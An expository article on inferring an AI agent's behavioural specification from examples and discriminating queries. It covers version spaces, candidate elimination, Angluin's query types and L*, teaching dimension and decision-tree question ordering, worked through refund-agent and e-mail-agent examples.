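# Choosing between candidate behaviour specifications for AI systems with discriminating test cases

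## Why one record of behaviour fits many rule sets

A behavioural specification is a set of rules that states, for each situation in its scope, what an AI system should or may do. People write such rules for customer-service agents, robots and chatbots. Often nobody has written down the complete rules, so a designer must infer them from examples such as past decisions, transcripts or demonstrations. Several specifications can agree with all the examples and still disagree about a case that has not come up yet, so the examples rarely show which specification is right. Machine-learning researchers developed a way to choose between such specifications in the late 1970s and 1980s, and software engineers and AI alignment researchers later adopted it. The designer finds a case on which the specifications disagree, asks someone who knows the right decision, and drops every specification that gave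 a wrong one.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) borrows two terms from Ortega and Maini. The ideal specification is what the designer intended, and the design specification is what the designer implemented. When a designer works from examples, the two can differ without any visible mistake, because the wrong rules may fit every example.

This situation is common in commerce. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), a test environment for building agents, a developer has to write the operating policy for a retailer's support agent from approved case transcripts, email archives and similar records. The records conflict on some points, and a few rules are known only to the simulated client.

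### A refund agent with two logged decisions

Suppose an AI agent at a much smaller shop decides refund requests from three yes/no features: whether the order is recent, whether the item is faulty, and whether the item is cheap. Its log holds two decisions. The agent approved a refund when all three features held and refused one when none did. The shop's manager has reviewed both decisions and agrees with them. Many rules would produce these two decisions, so the log doesn't show which rule the manager has in mind.

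Three yes/no features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible cases. A complete rule assigns "approve" or "refuse" to each case, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. The log gives the verdict for two cases and leaves the other six open, so 2^6 = 64 rules fit it. The strictest of these refuses all six unseen cases and the most lenient approves all six.

The 256 rules form the hypothesis space, which is the set of all specifications the method can consider. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) defines a hypothesis h as consistent with an example (i, o), an input and its output, if and only if h(i) = o. It defines the version space as the subset of the hypothesis space that is consistent with every example. Each specification in the version space is a candidate. In the shop, two examples have cut the hypothesis space of 256 rules to a version space of 64.

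If each of the 64 candidates counts equally, the log does not make either verdict on an unseen case more likely, because 32 candidates approve the case and 32 refuse it. Vidal concludes in *Unbiased Learner*, a university lecture slide, that a learner that admits every possible rule cannot generalise beyond its examples and would need to see every case. A longer log does not help much. With d yes/no features and n different cases in the log, 2^(2^d − n) rules still fit. For 20 features and 100,000 different logged cases, that is 2^948,576 rules.

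Any method that generalises must therefore prefer some rules to others. People do this without noticing, and few would consider a rule that approves all recent orders except those for cheap items in working condition. Even with such rules set aside, the training examples may fit more than one plausible idea of what someone meant, a problem called inductive ambiguity. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* illustrates it by retelling the story of an image classifier that learned to detect sunny weather instead of tanks.

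Suppose the designer of the refund agent can think of four natural rules: R1 approves if the order is recent; R2 if the item is faulty; R3 if the item is cheap; and R4 if the order is recent and the item is faulty. All four fit the log. Their verdicts on the six unseen cases are as follows.

| Case | Recent | Faulty | Cheap | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | approve | approve | refuse | approve |
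| B | yes | no | yes | approve | refuse | approve | refuse |
| C | no | yes | yes | refuse | approve | approve | refuse |
| D | yes | no | no | approve | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| E | no | yes | no | refuse | approve | refuse | refuse |
| F | no | no | yes | refuse | refuse | approve | refuse |

### Two questions or three

A discriminating test case, also called a distinguishing input, is an input on which at least two remaining candidates give different verdicts. All six cases in the table qualify, but they are not equally useful. Only R1 approves case D, so if the manager would refuse D, asking about it eliminates only R1 and leaves three candidates.

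Case B (recent, not faulty, cheap) divides the four candidates into two pairs, and case C (not recent, faulty, cheap) separates the two candidates in each pair. If the manager approves B and refuses C, only R1 remains. Refusing B and approving C leaves R2, approving both leaves R3, and refusing both leaves R4. Cases B and C form a narrowing suite, a set of test cases that includes, for every pair of candidates, at least one case that separates them. The idea of generating a whole suite in advance comes from *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025). The paper proposes this because the person who can rule on the cases may not be the person who writes the specifications, and with a complete suite the two need only one exchange.

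A fifth rule, R5, approves if at least two of the three features hold. If R5 replaces R4, there are still four candidates that fit the log, but no unseen case splits them evenly. When exactly two features hold, R5 and the two rules that look at those features approve, and the remaining rule refuses. When exactly one feature holds, only the rule that looks at it approves. Every question therefore separates one candidate from the other three. A designer may identify the right rule with the first question, but may need as many as three. If the manager's rule is R5, it always takes three, because each answer can rule out only one other candidate.

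Separating four candidates takes at least two yes/no questions, however well the questions are chosen. A series of k yes/no answers can come out in 2^k different ways. Each candidate predicts exactly one of these patterns, and the answers cannot separate two candidates that predict the same pattern. So k answers separate at most 2^k candidates, and separating N candidates takes at least log2 N answers, rounded up. For the full version space of 64 rules the minimum is six, which means asking about every unseen case.

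There is also an upper limit of N − 1 answers for N candidates, because any answer to a discriminating test case eliminates at least one candidate. Cunha and Macedo prove both limits for the smallest possible narrowing suite. The refund shop is at the lower limit with R4 and at the upper limit with R5. With four candidates, the limits differ by only one answer, but with a thousand they would be 10 and 999. Where a set of candidates falls between the limits depends entirely on how their verdicts overlap.

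A question can separate more candidate specifications when it has more than two possible verdicts. In *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark of retail return requests, a conversation can end in a full refund, a partial refund, a gift card, a refusal, a replacement, a referral to a human, or the customer giving up. A policy could prescribe any of the first six. With m possible verdicts per question, k answers could in principle separate m^k candidates, so two answers with six options each could separate 36, compared with four if each had two options.

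### The loop and what it presupposes

The designer collects the candidates, finds a case on which they differ, asks which verdict is right, discards the candidates that gave the wrong one, and repeats until no two remaining candidates differ on any case. Thornton (2026), in *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis*, describes the same pattern in the search for faults and secret keys in circuits, and identifies the two questions that govern it as how many candidates remain and which observation to request next.

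*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) turned the loop into an algorithm for rules about the order of events. In one example, a service robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. At one point the algorithm compares this correct rule with a weaker one, which requires only that every pickup be followed by a delivery at some later step. It finds a sequence on which the two rules differ: pickup, pickup, delivery. The weaker rule allows this sequence, but the user rejects it, so the algorithm discards the weaker rule and every other candidate that allowed the sequence. The run took 20 such questions, or 16 when the user also gave a hint in words.

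The algorithm identified all 36 target rules correctly, provided it compared all rivals. After ten initial labelled examples, it needed an average of 6.2 more questions when any sequence of events was possible, and 2.5 in simulated environments that allowed only some sequences, with up to 5.1 million candidate formulas. Both averages are well below log2 of 5.1 million, which is about 22, but they don't contradict the counting argument. They include much smaller sets of formulas, the ten initial answers also count, differently written formulas can state the same rule, and the argument limits the worst case rather than every run. The experimental setup also made the task easier, because a program that knew the target rule answered every question correctly and the researchers used the target's length to set the limit on formula length. The loop presupposes four such aids, which nobody supplies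 outside the laboratory.

The method needs a usable list of candidates. Sixty-four rules fit on a page and a computer can filter a few million formulas, but no machine can list 2^948,576 rules, so someone has to restrict the hypothesis space, for instance to rules of the form "approve if all of these features hold". That restriction leaves eight rules for the refund shop, seven of which fit the log. It also excludes R5, which can't be written in that form.

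The designer must also have a way to find discriminating test cases. In the shop, the designer can find them by looking at the table, but for long formulas a computer has to search, and it may find none. For example, a rule might require both "ordered within 7 days" and "ordered within 30 days". Deleting the 30-day condition changes no verdict, so no case can show whether the condition belongs there. *Optimal Learning of Specifications from Examples* (2016) covers conditions that depend on each other in this way. Its method replaces the missing input with a small group of inputs that together serve the same purpose. If two rules differ only on requests that the shop never receives, Roy and Huang treat them as equivalent relative to that environment and ask no questions to distinguish them.

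Each test case then needs an answerer, the person or system that rules on it, which the technical literature calls an oracle or a teacher. The loop uses only membership queries, which are questions about whether the intended rule allows one given case. It never uses equivalence queries, which would require the answerer to judge a whole rule and produce a counterexample if it is wrong. A manager who could not write down a refund policy can probably still say whether an old, faulty, cheap kettle deserves a refund. The manager may not always be able to answer, though, and a written policy may not help. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines an airline policy with a list of conditions that include travel insurance, which the policy elsewhere describes as enabling a refund. The list may restrict who can cancel, or only who gets money back after cancelling. OpenAI's GPT-5 adopted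 both readings in different trials of the same task. An answerer with only that text would have no basis for choosing between them.

Finally, the intended rule must be on the list. This assumption is called realizability, and its failure can go unnoticed. Suppose that the manager's rule is R5 but the designer has listed only R1 to R4. Asked about cases B and C, the manager approves both. The only candidate left is R3, which approves cheap items. Both answers were correct, yet R3 gives the wrong verdict on A and F, two of the six unseen cases. Cunha and Macedo point out that when a suite has exactly log2 N cases, every pattern of answers matches some candidate, which is why the error went undetected. A longer suite can reveal it. Suppose instead that the list holds R1, R2, R3 and R5 while the manager means R4. The manager then approves A and refuses B and C. No candidate matches that pattern,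 so the designer learns that the right rule is missing. A designer who had stopped after A and B, with only R2 remaining, would not have found out.

Adding rules to the list does not always solve the problem. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) objects that version-space learning assumes a language in which someone can state the intended rule, whereas an organisation may not yet know which variable its decisions depend on. If the manager actually bases decisions on how often the customer has returned things before, none of the 256 rules is right.

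### What the system does and what it should do

So far the designer has put every question to the manager. The designer could also run the refund agent on cases B and C, which takes less effort but shows which rule the agent follows, not which rule the manager intends. Suppose the agent follows R3 and the manager means R1. The agent approves both cases, so the loop correctly identifies R3 as the agent's rule. The manager approves B and refuses C, so the same loop correctly identifies R1 as the intended rule. The agent's error is approving C, and a designer who treated the agent's decisions as correct would write that error into the specification.

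Software testers know this problem from test oracles, the parts of tests that decide whether an output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of the use of language models in test oracles, classifies oracles by what they treat as the authority on correct behaviour. An oracle that relies on the existing code accepts whatever the code does now, so it will catch later changes but not a bug that is already there. An oracle that relies on a description of intended behaviour can catch both, if the description is right. Just over half of the studies in the review reached verdicts without any specification.

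A language model asked what a system should do can answer with what the system does. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found that a model was worse at recognising correct test conditions when the code it was shown contained a bug. It rejected one condition on the ground that the method "is expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the code. Newer models may do this less often. A simple precaution is to show the answerer the case but withhold the system's decision. The refund log needs similar care, because its two entries are evidence of the intended rule only because the manager reviewed them and agreed.

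## Learning a rule by asking about cases, 1977–1988

A designer can list four candidate rules in a table and cross them out, but 20 yes/no features allow 2^20 rules, slightly more than a million, even if every rule must have the form "approve if all of these features hold". Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, showed how to track such a set without listing it. He described the method in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy, and gave a fuller account in 1982.

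### Storing only the boundaries

One rule is more specific than another if the cases it approves are only some of those the other approves. "Recent and faulty" is more specific than "recent", which is the more general rule. Neither "recent" nor "cheap" is more specific than the other, since each approves orders that the other refuses. Mitchell's method, candidate elimination, stores only the most specific and the most general rules in the version space. Any rule that lies between a stored specific rule and a stored general rule also fits all the answers so far, so the stored rules determine the whole version space.

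The algorithm adjusts the boundaries after each answer. When the answerer approves a case, the algorithm removes every general rule that refuses it and loosens any specific rule that refuses it just enough to approve it. When the answerer refuses a case, the algorithm removes every specific rule that approves it and tightens any general rule that approves it just enough to refuse it.

The refund shop has eight rules of the restricted form, including the one with no conditions, which approves everything. If the manager's rule is R4 ("recent and faulty"), the boundaries move as follows.

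| Answer | Most specific | Most general | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log: all three features, approve | recent, faulty and cheap | approve everything | 8 |
| Log: no features, refuse | recent, faulty and cheap | recent; faulty; cheap | 7 |
| Case A (recent, faulty), approve | recent and faulty | recent; faulty | 3 |
| Case B (recent, cheap), refuse | recent and faulty | faulty | 2 |
| Case C (faulty, cheap), refuse | recent and faulty | recent and faulty | 1 |

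The general boundary can shrink, as it does after the answer on case B. The rule "recent" wrongly approves B, and tightening it gives "recent and faulty". The algorithm does not store this tightened rule separately because the boundary already contains the more general rule "faulty". After case C the boundaries coincide, and only R4 remains.

The boundaries are useful before they meet. Every candidate approves a case if every rule on the specific boundary approves it, and refuses a case if every rule on the general boundary refuses it. Once the manager has approved A, the refund agent can decide four of the eight possible cases and needs to refer only B, C, D and E to the manager.

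For rules of this form, the specific boundary is a single rule, but the general boundary can grow very long. For example, if 20 features are arranged in ten pairs, and ten refused orders each lack both features of a different pair but have the other 18, then every remaining rule must require at least one feature from each pair. The most general of these rules require exactly one from each pair, so ten answers produce a general boundary of 2^10 = 1,024 rules.

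Candidate elimination also never restores a rule it has removed, so one mistaken answer can exclude the intended rule for good. In *Generalizing Version Spaces*, Hirsh (1994) extended the approach to ambiguous and inconsistent data. His algorithm forms a separate version space for each piece of information and intersects them, so an uncertain answer can eliminate fewer rules than a firm one would.

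### Why the best question splits the candidates in half

After the log, seven rules remain. Three approve case A and four refuse it, whereas only "recent" approves case D. If N candidates are equally likely to be right and k of them approve a case, the answerer approves it with probability k/N, leaving k candidates, and otherwise refuses it, leaving N − k. The expected number left is (k² + (N − k)²)/N. This is 25/7 (about 3.6) for case A and 37/7 (about 5.3) for case D.

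The expression is smallest when k is half of N. A case with that value of k halves the version space whatever the answer, but some sets of candidates, like the shop's list with R5, have no such case.

The calculation assumes that all candidates are equally likely. If the designer thinks one candidate is as probable as all the others together, they should look for a case that separates it from the rest, because that splits the probability in half. The designer also needs a way to count or sample the rules between the boundaries, which can be difficult when the algorithm has stored only the boundaries.

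If an agent's session can run for any number of steps, there are infinitely many possible cases and rules. A method for learning such rules can't rely on halving the version space, because half of an infinite space is still infinite.

### Gold's learner, which only watches

If an agent sends e-mails on a customer's behalf, we can write each session as a string such as "ccs", where c means the customer confirms and s means the agent sends. A behavioural specification determines which strings the agent may produce. Computer scientists call a set of strings a language, and much of the theory of learning rules from examples grew out of the study of languages.

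In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a model of a learner that only observes examples. The learner reads strings one at a time and guesses the rule after each. It identifies the rule in the limit if it makes finitely many wrong guesses and then stays with the right one, whatever order the strings arrive in. It need not know when it has reached the right guess.

Gold found that what a learner can learn depends heavily on whether it sees forbidden strings as well as permitted ones. From permitted strings alone, it cannot learn a class of rules that contains both an infinite chain of increasingly lenient rules and a rule that permits whatever any rule in the chain permits. For example, "at most 0 sends", "at most 1 send", "at most 2 sends" and so on form such a chain, and "no limit" is the rule that combines them.

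The proof works by misleading the learner. Someone shows it sessions with at most one send until it guesses "at most 1", which it must eventually do to succeed on that rule. They then show it sessions with two sends until it guesses "at most 2", and so on. If every possible session eventually appears, the correct rule is "no limit", but the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on it.

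A company's archive of approved transcripts contains only permitted sessions. If none of them has more than five sends, the company may have a limit of five, or no customer may ever have needed six. A learner that sees every session, labelled as permitted or refused, can start from "no limit" and lower its guess to one less than the smallest number of sends refused so far, reaching the right limit after finitely many changes.

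Gold also considered a learner that chooses which strings to ask about. He showed that asking does not let the learner identify any additional classes, because a learner that cannot ask can wait until the string appears with its verdict. But Gold's model sets no limit on how long the learner waits, and it does not require anyone to know when the guess has become correct. A designer can ask only a limited number of questions and must at some point deploy the agent.

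### Exact learning and six kinds of question

In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) set a stricter goal, called exact identification or exact learning. The learner must stop and output a single final rule that agrees with the intended one on every case, however rare. Angluin also assumed realizability, meaning that the intended rule is among the candidates.

In return, the learner may ask questions. Angluin distinguishes six types, here with the intended rule as the set of cases it allows.

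| Query | Question to the answerer | If the answer is no, the answerer also gives |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Does the intended rule allow this case? | nothing further |
| Equivalence | Does this draft agree with the intended rule everywhere? | a case on which they differ |
| Subset | Does the intended rule allow everything the draft allows? | a case the draft wrongly allows |
| Superset | Does the draft allow everything the intended rule allows? | a case the draft wrongly refuses |
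| Disjointness | Does the intended rule refuse everything the draft allows? | a case both allow |
| Exhaustiveness | Does at least one of the two allow every possible case? | a case both refuse |

A counterexample to an equivalence query can show that the draft is too lenient or too strict. Angluin illustrates this with poker. The intended rule picks out the pairs of hands in which the first hand beats the second, and the draft is "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value". The draft is too lenient because it counts a pair of twos against a pair of jacks as a win, and too strict because it excludes queen-high against jack-high, which the first hand wins. Both cases are counterexamples, and a learning method has to work whichever counterexample it receives.

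Membership and equivalence queries complement each other. For example, one of Angluin's algorithms uses both to learn rules made of alternatives, each of which requires certain features to hold. In the refund shop, R5 approves if at least two of the three features hold, so it can be written as "recent and faulty, or recent and cheap, or faulty and cheap".

The algorithm starts with the draft "refuse everything" and makes an equivalence query. The manager might reply with an order that has all three features. The algorithm then removes one feature at a time, making a membership query after each removal. The manager still approves the order without "recent", but refuses it if either of the other two features is also removed. The algorithm therefore adds "faulty and cheap" to the draft as one of the rule's alternatives. Two more counterexamples supply the remaining alternatives, and a fourth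 equivalence query confirms the result. The run needs four distinct membership queries. For a rule with t alternatives and d features, the algorithm needs at most t + 1 equivalence queries and td membership queries.

### L*, step by step

The best-known algorithm of this kind is L*, which Angluin published in 1987. It learns any rule that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states. It starts in one of them, and each event moves it to a state that depends only on the current state and the event. It accepts a string of events if it ends in an accepting state. L* is given the set of possible events but not the number of states the rule requires.

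Angluin's learning algorithm needs someone to answer membership and equivalence queries, a role she calls the "minimally adequate teacher". *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) still takes this teacher as its starting point.

The rule for the e-mail agent is that each send (s) must have its own earlier confirm (c). Two confirms in a row still permit only one send. The rule allows "cs" and "ccs" but not "s" or "css".

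L* records the answers in an observation table, which *On Learning Nominal Automata with Binders* (2019) defines. Each row stands for the beginning of a session and each column for an ending. Each entry is the verdict on the session made by joining the two. If two beginnings have different rows, at least one ending gives them different verdicts, so the automaton must be in a different state after each beginning.

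The table has main rows, which represent possible states, and continuation rows, which extend each main row by one event. The algorithm checks two properties before it proposes a rule:

- The table is closed if every continuation row matches a main row. Otherwise some event leads to a state that the main rows do not yet include, and the algorithm turns that continuation into a main row.
- The table is consistent if any two main rows that match still match after the same further event. Otherwise the algorithm has treated two states as one, and it adds a column that separates them.

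**The first draft.** The table starts with the empty session as its only main row and the empty ending as its only column. L* queries the empty session, "s" and "c". The answerer allows the empty session and "c" but refuses "s". No main row has the entry "refused", so the table is not closed. L* makes "s" a main row and queries its continuations, "ss" and "sc". The answerer refuses both.

| Beginning | Type of row | Nothing added |
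|---|---|---|
| empty | main | allowed |
| s | main | refused |
| c | continuation | allowed |
| ss | continuation | refused |
| sc | continuation | refused |

This table is closed and consistent. It has two different rows, so L* builds an automaton with two states. The automaton stays in the accepting state as long as the customer only confirms, and any send moves it permanently to the rejecting state. This draft rule, "never send", fits all five answers. L* submits it as an equivalence query, and the answerer rejects it with the counterexample "cs", which the intended rule allows.

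L* adds the counterexample and all its prefixes as main rows, here "c" and "cs". It then needs verdicts on "cs" and on the new continuations "cc", "csc" and "css". The answerer refuses only "css". The table is closed but no longer consistent, because the rows for the empty session and "c" both contain "allowed", yet adding s to each gives "s", which is refused, and "cs", which is allowed. *Learning Regular Languages over Large Ordered Alphabets* (2015) notes that adding all the prefixes can create such inconsistencies in the original algorithm.

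L* therefore adds a column for the ending s. Four of its nine entries follow from earlier answers, and the other five require new questions about "sss", "scs", "ccs", "cscs" and "csss".

| Beginning | Type of row | Nothing added | s added | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | main | allowed | refused | waiting |
| s | main | refused | refused | broken |
| c | main | allowed | allowed | ready |
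| cs | main | allowed | refused | waiting |
| ss | continuation | refused | refused | broken |
| sc | continuation | refused | refused | broken |
| cc | continuation | allowed | allowed | ready |
| csc | continuation | allowed | allowed | ready |
| css | continuation | refused | refused | broken |

Every continuation row matches a main row, so the table is closed. The empty session and "cs" have matching rows, and the rows still match after adding c or s to both sessions, so the table is also consistent.

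**The final rule.** The three different rows give three states. The agent starts in "waiting", where it has no unused confirmation. A confirm moves it to "ready", and further confirms leave it there. A send from "ready" returns it to "waiting". A send from "waiting" breaks the rule and moves the agent to the third state, which it can never leave. L* submits this automaton, and the answerer accepts it.

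The run takes 14 distinct membership queries and two equivalence queries. The counterexample already gave the verdict on "cs", so a program that reuses it needs only 13 membership queries.

The University of Oxford's lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* present a later variant that saves more queries. It searches the counterexample for where the draft goes wrong and adds only one row and one column. On the e-mail rule, it adds "c" but not "cs" as a main row and needs 11 membership queries. Its main rows never match each other, so it needs no consistency check.

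### How the number of questions grows

Angluin gives a running time for L* that is polynomial in the number of states in the smallest automaton for the intended rule and the length of the longest counterexample. The bound does not depend on the number of possible rules, which is infinite. Each wrong draft leads to at least one new state, so a rule with n states never requires more than n equivalence queries. According to *Model Learning* (2019), a survey of such algorithms, the number of membership queries grows linearly with the number of event types and the length of the counterexamples, and quadratically with the number of states.

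The variant in the Oxford notes needs at most n²(1 + k) + n log2 m membership queries for a rule with n states, k event types and counterexamples of at most m events. The bound for the e-mail rule is 30 queries, and learning it took 11. For a rule with 100 states, ten event types and counterexamples of up to 64 events, the bound is 110,600, which is too many for a manager to answer, though a program could.

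A rule that is short in English can still have many states. "At most 1,000 sends" requires 1,002 states, one for each number of sends from 0 to 1,000 and one for sessions that exceed the limit. With two event types, the Oxford bound for this rule is about three million membership queries.

The answerer's choice of counterexample also affects the number of queries. If the answerer had rejected "never send" with a session of nine confirms followed by a send, the original L* would have added ten main rows instead of two. An answerer who always gives a shortest counterexample avoids this. According to the Oxford notes, the number of queries is then polynomial in the size of the smallest automaton alone.

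### What each question asks of the designer

The manager of the e-mail agent can usually answer membership queries, although some may seem odd. Five of the 14 sessions in the run continue after the agent has broken the rule, as "scs" does. L* has to query them because nothing in the algorithm specifies that a violation is permanent. A designer who builds in that fact can skip all five.

In other settings the learner may struggle to produce a realistic case. In Angluin's example, an expert judges X-rays of possible tumours, and the learner would have to generate a simulated X-ray with exactly the features needed for its query. Angluin also expects answers in practice to contain errors, including consistent ones that reflect the answerer's ignorance or bias.

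An equivalence query is far harder to answer, because to say "yes" correctly, the manager must know that the draft gives the right verdict on every possible session. A designer who could establish that would hardly need the learning algorithm. Angluin writes that it may be too much to expect a domain expert to answer such queries correctly.

The e-mail rule shows how a mistaken "yes" could happen. Its wording leaves open whether the agent may save up confirmations. If it may, two confirmations permit two sends, and the session "ccss" is allowed. The three-state automaton rejects "ccss" because the second confirmation doesn't change its state. Both readings give the same verdict on all 14 sessions in the membership queries, so only the second equivalence query could reveal the difference. A manager who looked over the three states and found them sensible might well answer "yes" to that query.

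If the manager did notice and replied with "ccss", L* would run into a different problem. An automaton that lets the agent save up to k confirmations needs k + 2 states, so no finite automaton can track an unlimited number. The intended rule would therefore be outside the hypothesis space, and L* could go on producing larger drafts and receiving counterexamples without ever finishing. With a limit of five saved confirmations, seven states would be enough.

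The manager's rejection of a draft is easier to trust than an approval, because it comes with a session on which the draft goes wrong, and anyone who can answer membership queries can check that session. An approval may mean only that the manager did not find such a session.

Subset and superset queries also cover every session that a draft allows or refuses, but they separate two concerns that a designer may want to treat differently. A subset query tests whether the draft permits anything it shouldn't. The draft "never send" would pass that test but fail a superset query, because it refuses sessions that the customer has authorised.

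Questions about a whole group of cases are sometimes easier than they look. Angluin suggests that, where realistic cases are hard to generate, subset, superset or disjointness queries in a higher-level language may be more reasonable to ask. For the e-mail agent, "May the agent ever send twice in a row?" is a disjointness query about all sessions that contain two consecutive sends. The manager can answer it from knowing what a confirmation is for, and the answer decides between the two readings, which 14 individual verdicts did not. But someone must first suspect that saved confirmations are the point in doubt, and L* provides no way to identify that.

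Angluin proposes replacing the equivalence query with randomly drawn test cases when a domain expert cannot confirm a whole rule. The learner then accepts a rule that is probably right on most of the cases that occur, instead of an exact one.

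## How many questions a large set of rules requires, 1976–2011

Random tests can check a finished draft, but the learner still needs answers about individual cases to produce one. Identifying one candidate among about a million takes at least 20 yes/no answers, the log2 N minimum, but the number required can differ enormously between two sets of rules of that size.

### Twenty questions or a million

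Suppose the shop now records 20 yes/no features of each request. A checklist rule approves a request if it has every feature on a given list. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible checklist rules.

Every checklist rule approves a request that has all 20 features, so the designer asks about 20 variants of that request, each missing one feature. If the manager refuses the variant without "recent", that feature is on the list; otherwise it is not. Each answer halves the version space, so 20 answers identify the rule, and no method can guarantee to identify it with fewer. Angluin's algorithm used this step to find the alternatives in R5.

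A single-case rule approves one exact combination of the 20 features and refuses everything else. There are 2^20 of these rules too, one for each combination. But unless the designer asks about the approved combination, the manager refuses, which eliminates only one rule. Angluin derives the worst case by imagining an answerer who refuses every case while at least two rules remain. Each remaining rule fits all the refusals, so the designer needs 1,048,575 questions to identify the right one. Even if all the rules are equally likely, the search takes about 524,000 questions on average. At one question a minute and 40 hours a week, the worst case would take the manager more than eight years.

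If the designer places no restriction on the rules, two rules can differ on only one combination, so the designer must ask about every combination that the log does not cover, as with the 64 rules of the original shop.

| Rules the designer considers | Number of rules | Minimum from counting | Questions needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist rules | 2^20 | 20 | 20 |
| Single-case rules | 2^20 | 20 | 1,048,575 |
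| All rules, with an empty log | 2^1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Removing every restriction on the rules requires only one more question than the single-case rules do, although it creates too many rules for any computer to list.

Angluin's bound for single-case rules still holds if the designer may also ask equivalence, subset and disjointness queries, provided that each draft is itself a single-case rule. A superset query, however, ends the search at once. In this query, the designer proposes a single-case rule and asks whether it allows everything the intended rule allows. If it doesn't, the only possible counterexample is the one combination the manager approves.

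Equivalence queries also become much more powerful if the draft can be any rule. Angluin describes a draft that approves a case whenever more than half of the remaining rules approve it. A counterexample then contradicts at least half of the remaining rules, so 2^20 rules require at most 20 such queries. This method requires someone who can compute the majority verdicts and a manager who can judge a draft on every possible case.

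Some sets of rules have no such shortcut. Angluin reports one that participants in a seminar at the University of California, Santa Cruz, constructed in 1987. Each of its N rules approves one case that all the others refuse, and refuses one case that all the others approve. There is also a case that every rule approves and one that every rule refuses. An answerer can always reply with a case that eliminates at most one rule, so the learner may need N − 1 questions even with all six types of query.

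Even when few questions are needed, computing a rule from the answers may take too long. L* can learn a rule that a small automaton checks, but a company's policy may combine several such rules, all of which a session must satisfy. Five rules with ten states each may need a combined automaton of up to 100,000 states. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* covers such combinations, as well as formulas built from "and", "or" and "not". It shows that if certain cryptographic problems, such as breaking RSA encryption, are as hard as experts believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn to predict the verdicts of all such rules, even with membership queries.

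### How many examples a helpful teacher needs

The designer has to search because they don't know the rule. A manager who does know it could choose the most informative examples. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measured how many examples such a teacher needs. A teaching sequence for a rule is a list of cases with their verdicts that fits that rule and no other in the class. The teaching dimension of a class C is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever rule needs the most cases:

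td(C) = max over rules c in C of (min length of a teaching sequence for c)

The cases must work for every learner that keeps only the rules consistent with them. This prevents the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code in which, say, showing the 17th case means "the 17th rule".

The teaching dimension is also a lower bound on the number of membership queries. Once a learner has identified a rule by asking about cases, those cases and their answers form a teaching sequence, so the learner must have asked about at least as many cases as the rule's shortest teaching sequence contains.

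If a refund deadline can be anything from 0 to 1,023 days, a designer who keeps halving the range needs ten questions to find it. A teacher who knows the deadline needs at most two examples to convey it, an approved request on the last permitted day and a refused one on the next day. Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, uses the same kind of rule to compare three ways of learning. With n random examples, the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n; with n chosen questions, it falls in proportion to 1/2^n; and with a teacher, the learner needs only two examples.

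For a checklist rule with three features out of 20, the teacher replaces 20 questions with four examples. One is an approved request that has only those three features, and the other three are refused requests that each lack one of them. Goldman and Kearns prove that a list of r features out of n requires min(r + 1, n) examples.

Teaching a single-case rule takes only one example, the combination it approves. Suppose the designer also considers the rule "refuse everything". To teach that rule, the manager would have to show all 1,048,576 combinations, because each refusal eliminates only one single-case rule. Adding this one rule raises the class's teaching dimension from 1 to 1,048,576. Goldman and Kearns show that if a class has the largest teaching dimension possible for its size, removing one suitable rule reduces the dimension to one.

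A manager can say "there are no exceptions" in one sentence, but no short list of examples can establish it if the learner considers every possible single exception. One remedy is to let the learner draw conclusions from what the teacher chose not to show. *On a Combinatorial Problem Arising in Machine Teaching* (2024) lists several later models of teaching, including recursive teaching, which dates from 2011. In that model, the learner can reason that the teacher would have shown an approved combination if there were one, so its absence suggests the rule is "refuse everything". This only works if the teacher selects examples in the way the learner expects, and the cases in an ordinary archive of past decisions may not have been selected that way.

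Short rules can also be hard to teach. Servedio (2001) proved in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that the teaching dimension can grow exponentially even for formulas of moderate length that use only "and" and "or".

Finding the shortest teaching sequence can be difficult. Each case eliminates the rivals that disagree with the intended rule on it, and the teacher wants the fewest cases that together eliminate every rival. Goldman and Kearns show that this is the set-cover problem, in which the goal is to cover a collection of objects with as few of the available sets as possible. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Repeatedly choosing the case that eliminates the most remaining rivals gives a sequence within a logarithmic factor of the shortest.

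### Choosing the order of questions

A designer who doesn't know the rule needs a plan that specifies the next question after every possible answer. Such a plan is a decision tree, with a test case at each branching point and a candidate at the end of each path. If the candidates are equally likely, the expected number of questions is the average path length.

Hyafil and Rivest (1976), in *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete*, proved that finding the tree with the shortest average path is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can find that tree for every set of candidates and cases. According to Adler and Heeringa (2005), in *Approximating Optimal Decision Trees*, Hyafil and Rivest took up the problem because others had put so much effort into finding an efficient algorithm.

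The usual substitute is the greedy strategy, which always picks the case that splits the remaining candidates most evenly, without regard to which cases will be useful afterwards. For example, suppose there are eight equally likely candidates, numbered 1 to 8. Candidates 1 to 4 approve case X, candidates 1 to 3 approve case Y, and candidates 4 and 5 approve case Z. Each candidate also has one case that it alone approves.

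The greedy strategy starts with X because it splits the candidates four to four. Each remaining case can then, at best, separate one candidate from the other three, so the whole search takes 3.25 questions on average. Starting with Y splits the candidates less evenly, three to five, but Z can then divide the five into two and three. This plan takes 3.125 questions on average.

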